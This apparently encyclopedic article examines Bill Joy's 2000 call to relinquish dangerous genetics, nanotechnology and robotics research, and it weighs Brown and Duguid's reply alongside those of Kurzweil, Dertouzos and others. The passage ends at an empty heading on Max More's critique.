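# John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid's reply to Bill Joy, and the debate over giving up dangerous technologies

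## Bill Joy's warning and his call for relinquishment

In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in Wired magazine in April 2000, the American computer scientist Bill Joy argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics could bring about human extinction, and that scientists should therefore give up some lines of research. He called this relinquishment. John Seely Brown of Xerox PARC, a research centre in Palo Alto, and the historian Paul Duguid answered within weeks that Joy's forecast left out the society that would use the technologies. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, the philosopher Max More and others defended continued research on different grounds. People on all sides often failed to separate the questions of whether the dangers are technically possible, whether anyone can steer the technologies, and what should be done.

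### Joy and the origin of the essay

As a graduate student at Berkeley, Joy led the design of a version of the Unix operating system that became a standard in universities. He co-founded the computer maker Sun Microsystems in 1982 and became its chief scientist in 1998 (Dixon 2000, in *Manifest Technology*). He had also co-chaired the President's Information Technology Advisory Committee, as Karin (2000) noted in a reply to the essay. When the magazine went on sale, Markoff (2000) observed that such warnings were not new but usually came from social critics or from scientists outside the mainstream. Most leaders of the computer industry expected the benefits of new technology to outweigh the harm. The choice of magazine added to the surprise. *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (Hughes 2007) called Wired "militantly pro-technology".

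Joy traced his worry to a conversation in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998, during a technology conference at which he and Kurzweil had both spoken. He was sitting with John Searle, a Berkeley philosopher who studied consciousness, when Kurzweil came over and the two resumed an argument from an earlier panel. Kurzweil held that technical progress would accelerate and that people would become robots or merge with them. Searle answered that this could not happen, because robots could not be conscious. Joy had until then thought of intelligent robots as science fiction, and it struck him that someone he respected expected them soon. (Searle's objection plays little part in the essay, since a machine that copies itself can do harm without being conscious.)

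Kurzweil gave Joy part of the manuscript of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which quoted a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who had killed three people with home-made bombs. Kaczynski argued that people might drift into depending on machines so much that they would have to accept the machines' decisions. Joy called the bombings murderous but admitted that he saw "some merit in the reasoning".

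Joy first gave a short version of his warning on 2 October 1999, in a talk to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences that the academy later printed as *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (2000). He already made the comparison with older weapons and expressed his fear of small groups, but he did not propose giving up research. He asked only for a discussion of "what we want to become".

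### The argument

Joy wrote the essay as a personal narrative. Put as premises and a conclusion, its argument runs as follows:

1. Within a few decades genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, which Joy abbreviated to GNR, will let people make new and very dangerous organisms and machines.
2. Some of these products will be capable of self-replication: they will make copies of themselves, so that one release can spread without further human action.
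3. Making them will take knowledge and cheap computers, not rare materials or state facilities, so small groups and individuals will be able to do it.
4. Nobody can rely on defences against them.
5. Therefore people should give up some lines of research.

Joy's dates depend heavily on Moore's law, the observation that the power of computer chips doubles at a steady rate. If power doubles every eighteen months, it doubles twenty times in thirty years, an increase of about a millionfold. Joy therefore expected that by 2030 people would be building machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. He thought this might be enough for an intelligent robot.

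Genetics was the most advanced of the three fields. Joy pointed out that American regulators had already approved about 50 genetically engineered crops for unlimited release. As an example of the danger, he described a "white plague", named after a Frank Herbert novel, in which an engineered disease spreads widely but kills selectively. He worried about accidents as well as attacks. Hughes describes an accident made public in 2001, in which Australian researchers trying to make a viral contraceptive for mice produced a mousepox virus that killed every mouse it infected. That experiment is much better evidence for Joy's fear that well-intentioned research could go wrong than anything he could cite from the other two fields.

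Joy feared molecular nanotechnology, the proposed building of machines and materials molecule by molecule. Reynolds (2003), in *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy*, contrasts it with ordinary manufacturing, which starts with a block of material and removes the excess. A molecular factory would build from the bottom up, as living cells do. Its basic tool would be the assembler, a programmable device the size of a bacterium that picks up individual atoms and presses them together until they bond. Joy thought the breakthrough to assemblers was "quite likely within the next 20 years". His example of the danger was "gray goo", assemblers that escape control and turn the living world into copies of themselves. The technology was still at the design stage when Joy wrote, and three years later Reynolds wrote that it "barely exists".

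Joy used the word "robotics" to include artificial intelligence. He feared that a species of intelligent robots would build improved versions of themselves and compete with people for resources. He compared the likely result, as the roboticist Hans Moravec had, to what happened when a land bridge joined the Americas and mammals from the north displaced many of the marsupials of the south.

Joy thought self-replication set these fields apart from earlier destructive technologies. In *An Interview with Bill Joy*, he explained to Walker that a factory has to make every bomb and somebody has to set each one off, whereas a person with influenza passes on something that makes more of itself. A single replicator that doubles its numbers thirty times becomes about a billion, which explains his alarm. It is less clear how far nanotechnology depends on self-replication. Kurzweil had written in 1999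 that nanotechnology would be neither practical nor economic without it, but Reynolds states that assemblers would not have to be able to reproduce. If Reynolds is right, the field could go ahead without its most dangerous product, and the case for giving up nanotechnology as a whole becomes much weaker.

Joy wrote of the technologies he feared that "knowledge alone will enable the use of them", and he coined the term "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". This was a forecast, since he conceded to Walker that biologists still needed laboratory experiments. But he expected them to do more and more of their design on computers, until the barrier to entry disappeared. His answers about whom to fear varied. He told Salon that "crazy people" worried him and commercial companies did not. He told Walker nearly the opposite, that a film villain concerned him less than a normal business venture with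 a disastrous result that nobody foresaw. The two fears call for different remedies, since rules that bind a company may not stop a lone attacker.

Joy's argument depends heavily on his claim about defence, because a good defence would make relinquishment unnecessary. K. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised molecular nanotechnology, had proposed a shield of tiny machines that would act as an immune system for the biosphere. Joy replied that such a shield might itself attack the biosphere, much as an immune system sometimes attacks the body, and he expected similar trouble with shields against engineered diseases and robots. He gave Walker the more general reason that a defence has to stop every virus, known and unknown, while an attacker needs only one to get through. This reasoning is persuasive if a single failure is fatal, but weaker for replicators that spread slowly enough for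 people to react. Hughes cites calculations that the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas published in 2000, which suggest that runaway nanomachines would probably starve, burn themselves up or grow slowly enough for countermeasures.

Joy quoted two estimates of the danger but gave none of his own. The philosopher John Leslie had put the risk of human extinction from all causes over the next five centuries at 30 percent or more. Kurzweil had remarked informally that humanity had "a better than even chance" of surviving. Neither estimate was for the risk from GNR alone. In his 1999 talk, Joy had also mentioned the doomsday argument, which Leslie had studied at length and which Joy called controversial. It treats each person as a random draw from all the humans who will ever live. The reasoning is that a very long human future would make us unusually early, so we should consider such a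 future less likely.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Joy's main comparison was with nuclear weapons, and he regretted that the physicists who built them had not stopped. In Salon's *Killjoy*, an interview of 10 April 2000, he listed seven ways in which the new technologies would be harder to regulate. The most important was that more people could get access to them. A nuclear programme needs a plant to refine uranium or plutonium, but when the danger lies in information, a designer needs only a personal computer, though Joy had in mind one at least 10,000 times faster than those of the day. Companies were developing the technologies, and the prospect of enormous wealth would make them resist control. Self-replication lets one person's act have wide effects, and Joy's example was the attacks that had disabled large websites that February, which he thought were probably the work of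 one person. No one can recall an organism after its release, whereas even a nuclear war would leave some life on Earth.

Joy's remaining points were the speed of change, the blurring of the line between machines and living things, and the difficulty of predicting anything specific when so many fields advance at once. That difficulty makes early regulation seem more urgent, but it also makes it harder to know which research to stop.

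### What relinquishment covered

Joy defined relinquishment as limiting the development of technologies that are "too dangerous", by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". Limiting knowledge goes further than most arms control, which forbids weapons but leaves the underlying science open. Joy's proposal covered fewer technologies than many readers assumed, since he wrote of relinquishing only certain technologies in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR), and he never listed them. He left that choice for later. If humanity could agree on what it wanted and where it was going, he wrote, "then we might understand what we can and should relinquish."

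Others interpreted the proposal for themselves. Howard (2002), in *Nanotechnology and Mass Destruction*, took Joy to regard nanotechnology itself as an evil, as some physicists had regarded the hydrogen bomb. Hughes treated the proposal as a global ban on the emerging technologies. Joy's later remarks are mixed. Reynolds cites a press report from October 2000 that Joy had qualified his call, and another from February 2001 in which he suggested that science should perhaps stop manipulating genes even if a new therapy might save a child. Yet another article from that February, summarised in the Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology Regulation?*, includes Joy among the supporters of guidelines for developing nanotechnology safely. That support is hard to reconcile with wanting the whole field closed. The essay is compatible with both a narrow list of forbidden projects and a very broad one,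 so a critic who attacks only the broad version has not answered all of it.

Joy's precedent for relinquishment was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries. By his account, the United States reasoned that such weapons were hard to invent but easy to copy, so inventing them would arm its own enemies. He cited the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 as relinquishments that nations had already written into law. He hoped that the abolition of nuclear weapons would follow and help make a habit of giving up dangerous technologies.

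Joy admitted that verification would be difficult, because the new technologies are mainly commercial and inspectors would have to tell forbidden work from legitimate work that looks much the same. He wanted a regime similar to the one for biological weapons but on an unprecedented scale, with checks on computer networks as well as at laboratories. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy, and he suggested new forms of intellectual property protection so that companies could open their work to inspectors without losing their secrets. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) called the intellectual property idea interesting but questioned whether the verification regime was practical. When Salon pressed him, Joy suggested a patent that is never published, then conceded that it sounded like Kafka and might make matters worse.

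The biological weapons treaty was a poor model because the regime Joy wanted to enlarge did not work. Hughes points out that it had no means of investigation or enforcement, and that the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme after signing the treaty. Talks on adding inspections began in the 1990s and failed in 2001, when the United States withdrew its support. Joy's argument about access also weakens his proposal, because technologies that are easier for small groups to use are harder for inspectors to find. Reynolds notes that nanotechnology researchers often built their own microscopes and that their work had no telltale equipment comparable to a uranium plant.

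In addition to enforcement by inspectors, Joy called for scientists and engineers to adopt a strong code of conduct resembling the Hippocratic oath, and to report violations even if they would suffer greatly for it. He wrote that this would answer an appeal by the physicist Hans Bethe, a senior veteran of the project that built the atomic bomb, for all scientists to stop work on weapons of mass destruction.

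Joy gave a smaller role to the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists have discussed arms control since 1957. He meant them as a place for discussion, with no part in enforcement. He thought they had started about fifteen years too late, and he proposed that the American Academy take up GNR as an extension of its work with them. The essay thus includes institutions (treaties, inspections, a professional code and a forum), but little on how to get governments and companies to accept them. Joy told Salon that the world was "a very long way from any prospect of any action".

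### Chronology, March 2000 to 2001

- **13 March 2000:** Wired's April issue goes on sale, and Markoff reports on the essay.
- **17 March 2000:** The Register publishes its review.
- **1 April 2000:** Joy debates Moravec and others at Stanford University before about 1,000 people.
- **10 April 2000:** Salon publishes its interview with Joy.
- **April 2000:** Brown and Duguid publish their first reply.
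- **July 2000:** Wired prints responses to the essay.
- **14 July 2000:** Karin, who directed a national partnership for scientific computing, replies in HPCwire.
- **23 October 2000:** Interactive Week publishes the reply by Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise + Peril*.
- **30 October 2000:** Wired News reports on Joy's current position.
- **February 2001:** Joy meets a panel of scientists and ethicists at Grace Cathedral in San Francisco.
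- **2001:** Brown and Duguid's longer reply appears as a chapter of *The Invisible Future*.

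## Brown and Duguid's argument, and whether Joy answered it

John Seely Brown was chief scientist of Xerox and ran Xerox PARC through the 1990s. Paul Duguid, a historian of Portuguese commerce, worked at the University of California, Berkeley, and consulted for PARC. He and Brown had just written a book together, *The Social Life of Information*.

Brown and Duguid replied to Joy twice. *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000) makes their case in a few pages. The Industry Standard, a business magazine, published it on 13 April 2000, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science reprinted it in its yearbook for 2001. *Don't Count Society Out* (2001) expands the case into a book chapter, with more history, a discussion of self-replication and a call for new institutions. The chapter takes the danger more seriously than the first reply. It grants that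 people may do a good deal of damage with GNR and disputes only that they are likely to destroy society as a whole.

### The steps of the argument

Brown and Duguid began by criticising the way people forecast. Joy could see a technological juggernaut coming, they wrote, but he could see no controls on it. They blamed this on tunnel vision, because he ignored the people and institutions around the technology. In the chapter they traced the habit to technological determinism, the belief that technology determines social outcomes, so that anyone who understands the technology can predict the future. Optimists and pessimists share this belief, which helps explain how Wired could move so quickly from years of promoting technology to publishing Joy's alarm. To test the belief, they examined the prediction that computer networks would free office workers to set up in business on their own. American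 labour statistics showed that the number of self-employed people outside farming instead fell between 1994 and 1999, as the internet spread, which had not happened in any five-year span since 1960.

Brown and Duguid also wrote that forecasters tend to count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", treating every step after the first as trivial. They found three such leaps in Joy's essay: from genetic engineering to a white plague, from computer simulations to runaway nanotechnology, and from self-copying peptides (short chains of amino acids) to a robot species. They knew the nanotechnology case firsthand, because Drexler and his colleague Ralph Merkle had worked with them at PARC. Simulations there showed that molecular devices could exist in theory, but nobody had laid out a detailed route from the simulations to a practical system. This objection is about feasibility and has little to do with society,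 so it would hold even if no regulator or protester ever took an interest in nanotechnology. It gets weaker with each step that engineers take.

Brown and Duguid rejected determinism and argued that technology and society co-evolve, so that each "drives, restrains and accelerates change in the other". The printing press and the railway changed society, but courts, governments, markets and social movements also redirected both technologies. If this is right, nobody can predict the future from the technology alone. But the future is not necessarily safer than Joy thought, because society can speed a technology up as well as slow it down. Joy's essay already included social forces that speed technology up, such as the pursuit of profit and the danger of an arms race, so the charge that he left society out is too broad. A fairer criticism is that he gave too little weight to the social forces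 that already slow technology down.

Brown and Duguid end by arguing that warnings can help prevent the dangers they describe. They call the forecasts of the economist Thomas Malthus and the novelist H. G. Wells self-unfulfilling prophecies, because each man alerted society to a danger, society acted, and the danger did not arrive. On this view, Joy's alarm is itself one of the brakes he could not see. It also means that the failure of past prophecies is a poor reason to ignore a new one. Brown and Duguid accept this, and conclude that society must "take the necessary action to prove them wrong".

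### Nuclear power, modified crops and Malthus

Nuclear power is their main example. In 1940 the physicist R. M. Langer predicted in Collier's magazine that a nuclear plant the size of a typewriter would power a car and that households would draw heat and light from their own uranium. A book of 1945 expected the car industry to replace America's 30 million cars with atomic ones within a few years. In 1974, during the oil crisis, experts forecast some 4,000 nuclear power plants in the United States by the end of the century. The country had about 100 when Brown and Duguid wrote, so the forecast was about forty times too high. (They give no source for the 4,000.)

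The short reply credits this to the environmental movement, antinuclear protests, concerned scientists, the neighbours of Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, regulators and treaties. The chapter adds money, military interests and the coal and gas industries. Neither text works out how much each contributed, though the lesson depends on it. The energy analyst Amory Lovins (2017), in a commentary on Joy's essay that he first wrote in about 2000, argued that nuclear power had "died of an incurable attack of market forces". By his figures, it had cost more than a trillion dollars in the United States and delivered less energy than biomass. His explanation is compatible with Brown and Duguid's, since they count markets among the social institutions that shape technology. But it makes their example less reassuring, because high costs will stop a technology that loses money, and Joy feared technologies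 that would be cheap to use and enormously profitable.

Power stations are also a poor comparison because Joy compared GNR with nuclear weapons. The forces that kept reactors out of homes did not stop governments from stockpiling bombs. The day before the short reply appeared, Piller (2000) observed in *Tech Patriarch Sees Need to Keep Robotic, Genetic Genies in Bottle* that nuclear weapons were still spreading while the US Senate refused to ratify a test ban. Governments have avoided nuclear war since 1945, which is some evidence that institutions can restrain a dangerous technology. But only a few governments have had to show that restraint, and Joy expected GNR to give individuals comparable power.

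Genetically modified crops fit the argument better, because the public intervened against an industry that expected to make a lot of money. In early 1999 the agricultural companies seemed unstoppable. Within two years they faced legal and regulatory barriers in Europe and protests in India, and Monsanto had suspended research on sterile seeds. According to the chapter, Aventis CropScience earned less than $1 million from licensing StarLink, an engineered corn that contaminated other crops, and was spending hundreds of millions to deal with the contamination.

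A company that remembers StarLink has a strong reason to be careful, but the costs came only after the engineered corn had got into the grain supply. That delay is tolerable for a crop that farmers can uproot, but not for an organism that nobody can recall. Restraints on engineered crops also came late. By Joy's account, which Dixon quotes, more than half of the world's soybeans and a third of its corn already contained genes from other forms of life.

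Brown and Duguid use Malthus as their example of arithmetic that goes wrong. He argued that population grows geometrically while food production grows only arithmetically. A population that doubles every 25 years doubles eight times in two centuries, growing to 256 times its original size (2⁸ = 256). If food production rises every 25 years by the amount produced at the start, it reaches nine times its original level over the same period. Brown and Duguid compare the 256 with what happened. World population grew about sixfold, or one doubling roughly every 77 years, and food production kept pace.

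This comparison damages Malthus less than it seems to, because the 256-fold increase was his calculation of how population would grow without limits, not a forecast. In a passage quoted in the chapter's own notes, he argued that scarcity would hold population down to the food supply. He was wrong about the limits, since farming became far more productive and birth rates fell lowest in rich countries, where his theory implied they would be highest. That is still tunnel vision, but the error was more in his account of society than in his extrapolation.

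The two texts also disagree about what Malthus's warning achieved. In the short reply, Brown and Duguid write that he helped prevent the future he predicted, but they offer no evidence that anyone grew more food or had fewer children because of him. The chapter attributes the improvement to better farming and the move to cities, and it describes Malthus's influence as harmful because his reasoning provided a justification for the repressive Poor Laws of the nineteenth century. The second account has better support, but it removes one of the two original examples of a self-unfulfilling prophecy. The chapter replaces it with J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who warned of the dangers of the atomic age.

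### What the longer chapter adds

Brown and Duguid answered Joy's fear of self-replication by arguing that every replicator depends on its surroundings, which people can change. For example, an Australasian seaweed that escaped from aquariums spread over the sea floor off France and California because the habitat suited it and had no predators. People have fought disease by organising to wash their hands, regulate burials and report infections, and they can disconnect their machines to guard against computer viruses. Brown and Duguid admit in the chapter that such measures can do harm, as when DDT killed malarial mosquitoes but also damaged other species.

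This argument is strongest for nanotechnology and robots. Merkle had pointed out that artificial replicators "function in carefully controlled artificial environments", and the first ones would be fragile. The argument is weakest for engineered disease, because evolution has already made pathogens hardy and the human body is a suitable environment for them. The chapter notes that a virus which kills too efficiently destroys its own means of spreading. It would still kill people before dying out, though, and an attacker might not care whether it lasts.

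Joy told an audience at Harvard in May 2000 that engineered pathogens were also his most immediate worry, according to Castillo's *Chief Sun Scientist Worries About Technology's Effects*. Some responses in Wired's *Rants & Raves* (2000) raised similar concerns. The physicist Freeman Dyson wrote that the real dangers came from biotechnology, not nanotechnology. Rich Gold, a manager at PARC itself, thought that genetic engineering called for about as much caution as plutonium.

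Brown and Duguid also argued that laboratories watch one another. Scientists in connected laboratories can notice a release, trace its source and share what they know about countermeasures. This answers the fear of accidents in established research centres well, but it does little about someone who works alone. In a footnote, they conceded that people who cut themselves off from social networks, as Kaczynski did, can be a significant threat, "though hardly to society as a whole". Joy argued that this would stop being true once such people had access to GNR, and the footnote gives no reason to think otherwise.

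The chapter's warning about civil liberties has held up better. Brown and Duguid argued that people who overestimate a threat may come to see their liberties as "an expendable luxury". Joy's proposals soon gave them grounds for concern. At Harvard he said that the law would have to distinguish more precisely between speech and computer code used as a weapon, and that "We may have to amend the Constitution." Scheinin (2001), in *Guiding Science*, reported that Joy suggested limits on free speech at the Grace Cathedral forum in February 2001 to stop the spread of dangerous technical knowledge.

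Finally, the chapter calls for "radically new institutions". Brown and Duguid took their model from the political scientist Robert Putnam's history of the United States around 1900, when industrial change and mass migration had strained the old social order. Americans responded with antitrust laws and with organisations such as the Red Cross, the American Civil Liberties Union and the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People. In the atomic age, the United States set up the Atomic Energy Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Brown and Duguid wanted people to put as much energy into institutions as into technology, but they did not describe an institution that would deal with GNR.

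In an interview with Gill (2001), in *Technology, Society, and the Future*, Brown repeated that both utopian and apocalyptic forecasts had "left society out". He also admitted that people understood little about what the new institutions would be. His only example was Greenpeace, which had used the internet to gain influence out of proportion to its size. A campaigning group like this can embarrass a company into changing its plans, but it has no power to inspect a laboratory.

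### Whether society would act in time

Brown and Duguid's confidence rests on past successes, which are weak evidence about the risk of extinction. Any society that can look back on its past has survived so far, so its record could never include a fatal failure. Many of their examples are also corrections made after some harm had occurred. People living near Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, for instance, were worried about accidents that had already happened. With fossil fuels, even a long warning had not been enough. Peter Tabuns of Greenpeace Canada told Wired that the evidence against them was mounting daily, yet changing course was still extraordinarily hard.

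A better example for their case is recombinant DNA, which the chapter mentions only in passing. In the mid-1970s molecular biologists suspended some of their own experiments and met at Asilomar, in California, to agree on rules for containment. Dyson thought they had behaved far more responsibly than the physicists of the 1940s. The computer scientist Larry Smarr recalled that a serious accident was very unlikely and the cost of containment very great, but that the scientists' restraint won public confidence and the field flourished. The biologists acted before any disaster, but they did so partly by giving up a line of research for a time, which is a small instance of the relinquishment Joy wanted. Agreement is also much easier to reach among a few specialist laboratories than among everyone with a powerful computer.

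These cases refute Joy's remark that the new century had "no brakes", but they cannot show that the brakes would work the first time against an irreversible harm.

### Individual refusal and collective measures

Brown and Duguid described Joy's remedy inaccurately. They wrote that he wanted scientists of good conscience to refuse to work on dangerous technologies, judged this weak compared with the threat, and offered institutions as the alternative. Joy's essay did include refusal, in its appeal for a scientific oath. But his "shining example of relinquishment" was a government decision, the United States' abandonment of biological weapons. He also wrote about treaties and international inspection, which Brown and Duguid's chapter does not discuss.

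By leaving them out, Brown and Duguid missed a stronger criticism. Piller called the Biological Weapons Convention "a thin reed" for Joy's argument, because countries had violated it and because the defensive research it permits is almost identical to offensive research. Brown and Duguid could have asked Joy why the next treaty would do better, but they would then have faced the same question about their own new institutions.

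The two positions still differ. Joy wanted institutions that would close off some kinds of research, while Brown and Duguid wanted institutions that would influence how that research developed and how people used it.

### What Joy said afterwards

No known reply by Joy names Brown or Duguid, but one may well exist. By October 2000 he was giving at least one talk a week, and he also wrote an op-ed for the Washington Post and an article for Resurgence, *Forfeiting the Future* (2001), and gave an interview to The Ecologist. The responses that Wired printed in July 2000 include nothing from Brown, Duguid or Joy.

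Joy told Salon on 10 April 2000 that "there isn't much dispute" about his analysis of the problem. He could not have been dismissing Brown and Duguid's short reply, which appeared three days later. The same interview makes it hard to classify him as a determinist. He said that advances driven by Moore's law were going to happen "for sure", but he rejected Moravec's view that people should welcome their replacement by machines. He also pointed out that people had designed the American Constitution and chosen to have a social safety net, and he expected many of the problems to need ethical and political fixes.

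Joy came closer to answering their argument in his interview with Walker that year. He said that technology was moving about a thousand times faster than culture, and that society's ways of reaching collective agreement could not keep up. "We'll have to develop some new mechanisms," he concluded. He gave no basis for the figure of a thousand, but the argument does not need an exact number. If society responds much too slowly, the restraint Brown and Duguid were counting on will come after the damage.

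A footnote in the chapter contains a possible answer. It discusses the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who had suggested that technology was "erupting" while society fell behind. Brown and Duguid objected that this assumes technology has a logic of its own, independent of society. The objection is not decisive, because two things can influence each other and still change at different speeds. Brown seems to have accepted this when he told Gill that the new institutions would have to "move with the speed of the technological advance". He and Joy were close to agreement on this point by 2001.

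Joy's most concrete response to the problem of institutions appeared in the French newspaper Libération on 24 August 2000 (Joy 2000). He asked whether people could create institutions that expressed their collective values democratically, and cited the file-sharing service Napster as an early sign of technology developing faster than the law. He proposed an oath for scientists, public debate about the risks, compulsory insurance for companies that use dangerous techniques, and secure laboratories under international control for work such as research on the smallpox genome. He wanted to ban only a few technologies outright, including unlimited nanotechnology. Most of these proposals would regulate research but let it continue, which puts Joy much nearer to Brown and Duguid's position than their account of him suggests. Compulsory insurance would also provide the kind of feedback they wanted,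 because a company would pay for the risk before an accident instead of afterwards, as Aventis did.

At Grace Cathedral, Joy heard another version of the argument from past success. Ken Culver, a geneticist at the drug company Novartis, said that bioterrorism was much discussed but had not happened. Joy replied that the outlook was getting darker. Scheinin mentions two recent reports in this connection, one of the Australian mousepox accident and one that Russian scientists had created a vaccine-resistant anthrax in 1990. Both are evidence that the dangers were becoming more feasible, but they are weaker evidence of whether institutions could contain them.

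Joy discussed his critics in Reiss (2003), *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, a Wired interview given after he had left Sun. He stood by everything he had written and said that very few of the criticisms were "well-considered". He thought the most interesting ones concerned what people should do. These could include Brown and Duguid's call for institutions, but he named nobody. He said the essay would have been less striking if it had proposed solutions, and that his Washington Post op-ed, which listed a few, had received less attention than he wished. He had also written two book manuscripts. The first was a wake-up call, which he thought people no longer needed. The second set out remedies, and he was holding it back because he was not satisfied with them.

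Joy also answered, in effect, the worry about civil liberties when he told Reiss that people might have to give up some of the power of high technology to keep their liberties. He no longer looked to governments for this, since he thought centralised strategies did not work. He wanted scientific communities to police themselves and international organisations to promote ethical conduct, which is closer than his original essay to the remedy Brown and Duguid had attributed to him in 2001. When Reiss asked what would get scientists to accept being told what to do, Joy answered, "Catastrophe," whereas Brown and Duguid had expected warnings like his to be enough to make society act. Three years later, Huang (2006), in *How much do we need to know?*, found him still arguing for limits on access to dangerous information, and now trying to act on his message through a $200 million initiative at his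 venture-capital firm.

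## How Kurzweil, More and others replied

Brown and Duguid objected mainly to how Joy inferred a technology's consequences. Some other critics doubted that the dangers were real. Kurzweil and More agreed that many of them were but rejected Joy's remedy, and Moravec did not think it would be a disaster if machines replaced people.

### Whether the dangers were real

Kurzweil agreed with Joy that the technologies Joy feared were feasible. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, recalled that he often ended up defending Joy's forecasts in public debates, and that he had helped bring the dangers to Joy's attention. He thought most sceptics held an "intuitive linear" view of progress, assuming that technology would keep advancing at its present pace when that pace was growing exponentially.

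Kurzweil estimated that the rate of fundamental change doubled about every ten years, so that the 21st century would bring some 20,000 years of progress at the current rate. Counting each decade at its final rate gives about that figure, since 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460, while counting each at its starting rate gives half as much. Either way, the estimate requires the doubling to continue for a whole century, and Kurzweil's evidence for that was past trends in fields such as computing and brain scanning. He also stated Moore's law more strongly than Joy did. Under Joy's version, computers become about a million times as powerful in thirty years, while under Kurzweil's, a quadrupling every two years, they become about a billion times as powerful (4¹⁵).

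Michael Dertouzos, who directed the Laboratory for Computer Science at MIT, opposed relinquishment because he thought nobody could forecast well enough to justify it. Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy* quotes his column in Technology Review. He argued that people still cannot say whether cars have been good or bad for society, so they can hardly judge a technology in advance. He added that faster chips would not necessarily become smarter, let alone copy themselves. He thought people should wait for evidence of danger, although waiting makes sense only if the first accident is likely to be small.

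*Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos* continued the argument in the same magazine. Kurzweil wrote that machines were already getting smarter, and described a conversation with a German speaker in which a computer translated both sides aloud. He pointed out that self-replication requires little intelligence, since computer viruses can do it. His best answer, since it does not depend on a theory of exponential growth, was that people can recognize, without foreseeing every use of a technology, the danger in every college biology laboratory being able to make new pathogens.

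Dertouzos replied that the exponential change in machines does not extend to the people who use them, whose needs have stayed much the same for thousands of years. He denied that a program that could handle speech in a narrow setting was intelligent, and he thought nobody knew whether machine intelligence would arrive. That uncertainty is a good reason to distrust Kurzweil's dates, but it is a weaker reply to Joy, whose argument required only a serious chance of disaster.

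Dertouzos also argued that technology would not increase the share of evil uses, because the ratio of good to evil uses follows the ratio of good to evil people, which hardly changes. But Joy feared that each malicious person would be able to do far more harm, which could happen even if that ratio stayed constant. Dertouzos nevertheless accepted Kurzweil's practical measures as partial remedies: ethical guidelines, regulation, technical defences and computer-assisted surveillance.

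George Gilder, the technology writer whose 1998 conference brought Joy and Kurzweil together, also doubted the dangers in an essay with Richard Vigilante. Kurzweil answered them much as he answered Dertouzos. He agreed with them in opposing broad relinquishment but thought they were wrong to dismiss the dangers as infeasible.

According to Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia*, the roboticist Raj Reddy told a Carnegie Mellon conference in October 2000 that none of the predictions of Joy, Kurzweil or Moravec would come true, because society would not invest billions of dollars to create robots that exceed human abilities. His reasoning resembles Brown and Duguid's, but it assumes that building such robots takes one large decision. Moravec expected the robots to develop from a series of useful products, first factory vehicles that map their surroundings and later robot vacuum cleaners,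 each with its own market.

### Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment

Kurzweil agreed that people should give up some technology and described his dispute with Joy as one about "granularity". Kaczynski wanted to renounce all modern technology, while Joy, as Kurzweil read him, wanted to give up whole fields such as nanotechnology. Kurzweil proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which researchers give up specific dangerous designs but continue working in the field.

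He argued that the fields should stay open, partly because nanotechnology came from a trend towards smaller components throughout industry, so there was no central project to close. He also said that any country abandoning such technologies would be committing "economic suicide", and that people with cancer would lose treatments because someone else might misuse the research. Finally, he argued that a ban would drive the work underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly on the expertise. However, a secret group would have to manage without the suppliers, trained staff and published results of an open field, which weakens this last argument.

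Kurzweil supported his case by quoting Kaczynski, who had written that modern technology is a unified system, so nobody can remove the bad parts and keep the good ones. Kurzweil agreed that the benefits and risks were deeply entangled. But if they were completely inseparable, fine-grained relinquishment would fail too. His position requires that people can separate dangerous designs from useful ones, even where they cannot do so for whole fields.

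Kurzweil gave two examples of designs to rule out. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded, proposed that nanotechnologists should not develop machines able to copy themselves in a natural environment. Kurzweil also suggested banning physical replicators that carry their own instructions for replication. The alternative was Merkle's "broadcast architecture", in which a machine can build a copy of itself but has to fetch the instructions from a secure central server. If the operators withhold the instructions, the copying stops.

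Drexler described a related machine that stops working unless someone supplies an ingredient that is rare in nature. Both designs deliberately make the machine depend on its surroundings, as Brown and Duguid expected early replicators to do anyway. They would protect well against accidents, but a malicious designer could leave the safeguard out.

The broadcast architecture is also impossible in ordinary biology, because organisms carry their own DNA. Kurzweil thought that nanotechnology might eventually replace DNA and bring living cells under the same control. That would come much too late to stop engineered pathogens, which he expected to be the first danger to arrive.

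Kurzweil therefore added regulators, technical "immune" responses and police surveillance. He noted that intelligence agencies were already scanning telephone calls for particular words, and called balancing privacy and protection a profound challenge. Joy's inspections raised the same difficulty, so a critic who rejects Joy's plan because it would reduce privacy should have doubts about Kurzweil's too.

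Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that defences could keep up. People had once feared that viruses would destroy the networks they spread through. Instead, defences improved, and Kurzweil put the damage at much less than a tenth of 1 percent of the benefit of computers and networks, though he gave no source. Joy (2000) had already argued in *Why the future doesn’t need us* that replication in a computer network was a nuisance that could at worst disable a machine or a network, whereas the new technologies could do great damage in the physical world.

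Kurzweil thought it helped his case that computer viruses rarely kill anyone. He argued that more people write them for that reason and the public responds casually, so people would put much more effort into stopping a lethal replicator. He was probably right about the effort. However, programmers learned to stop viruses by studying ones that had already infected machines, and society could not tolerate many outbreaks of a lethal pathogen while learning to stop it the same way. The low average damage from computer viruses is also weak evidence about the worst case, which was what worried Joy.

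### More's two charges

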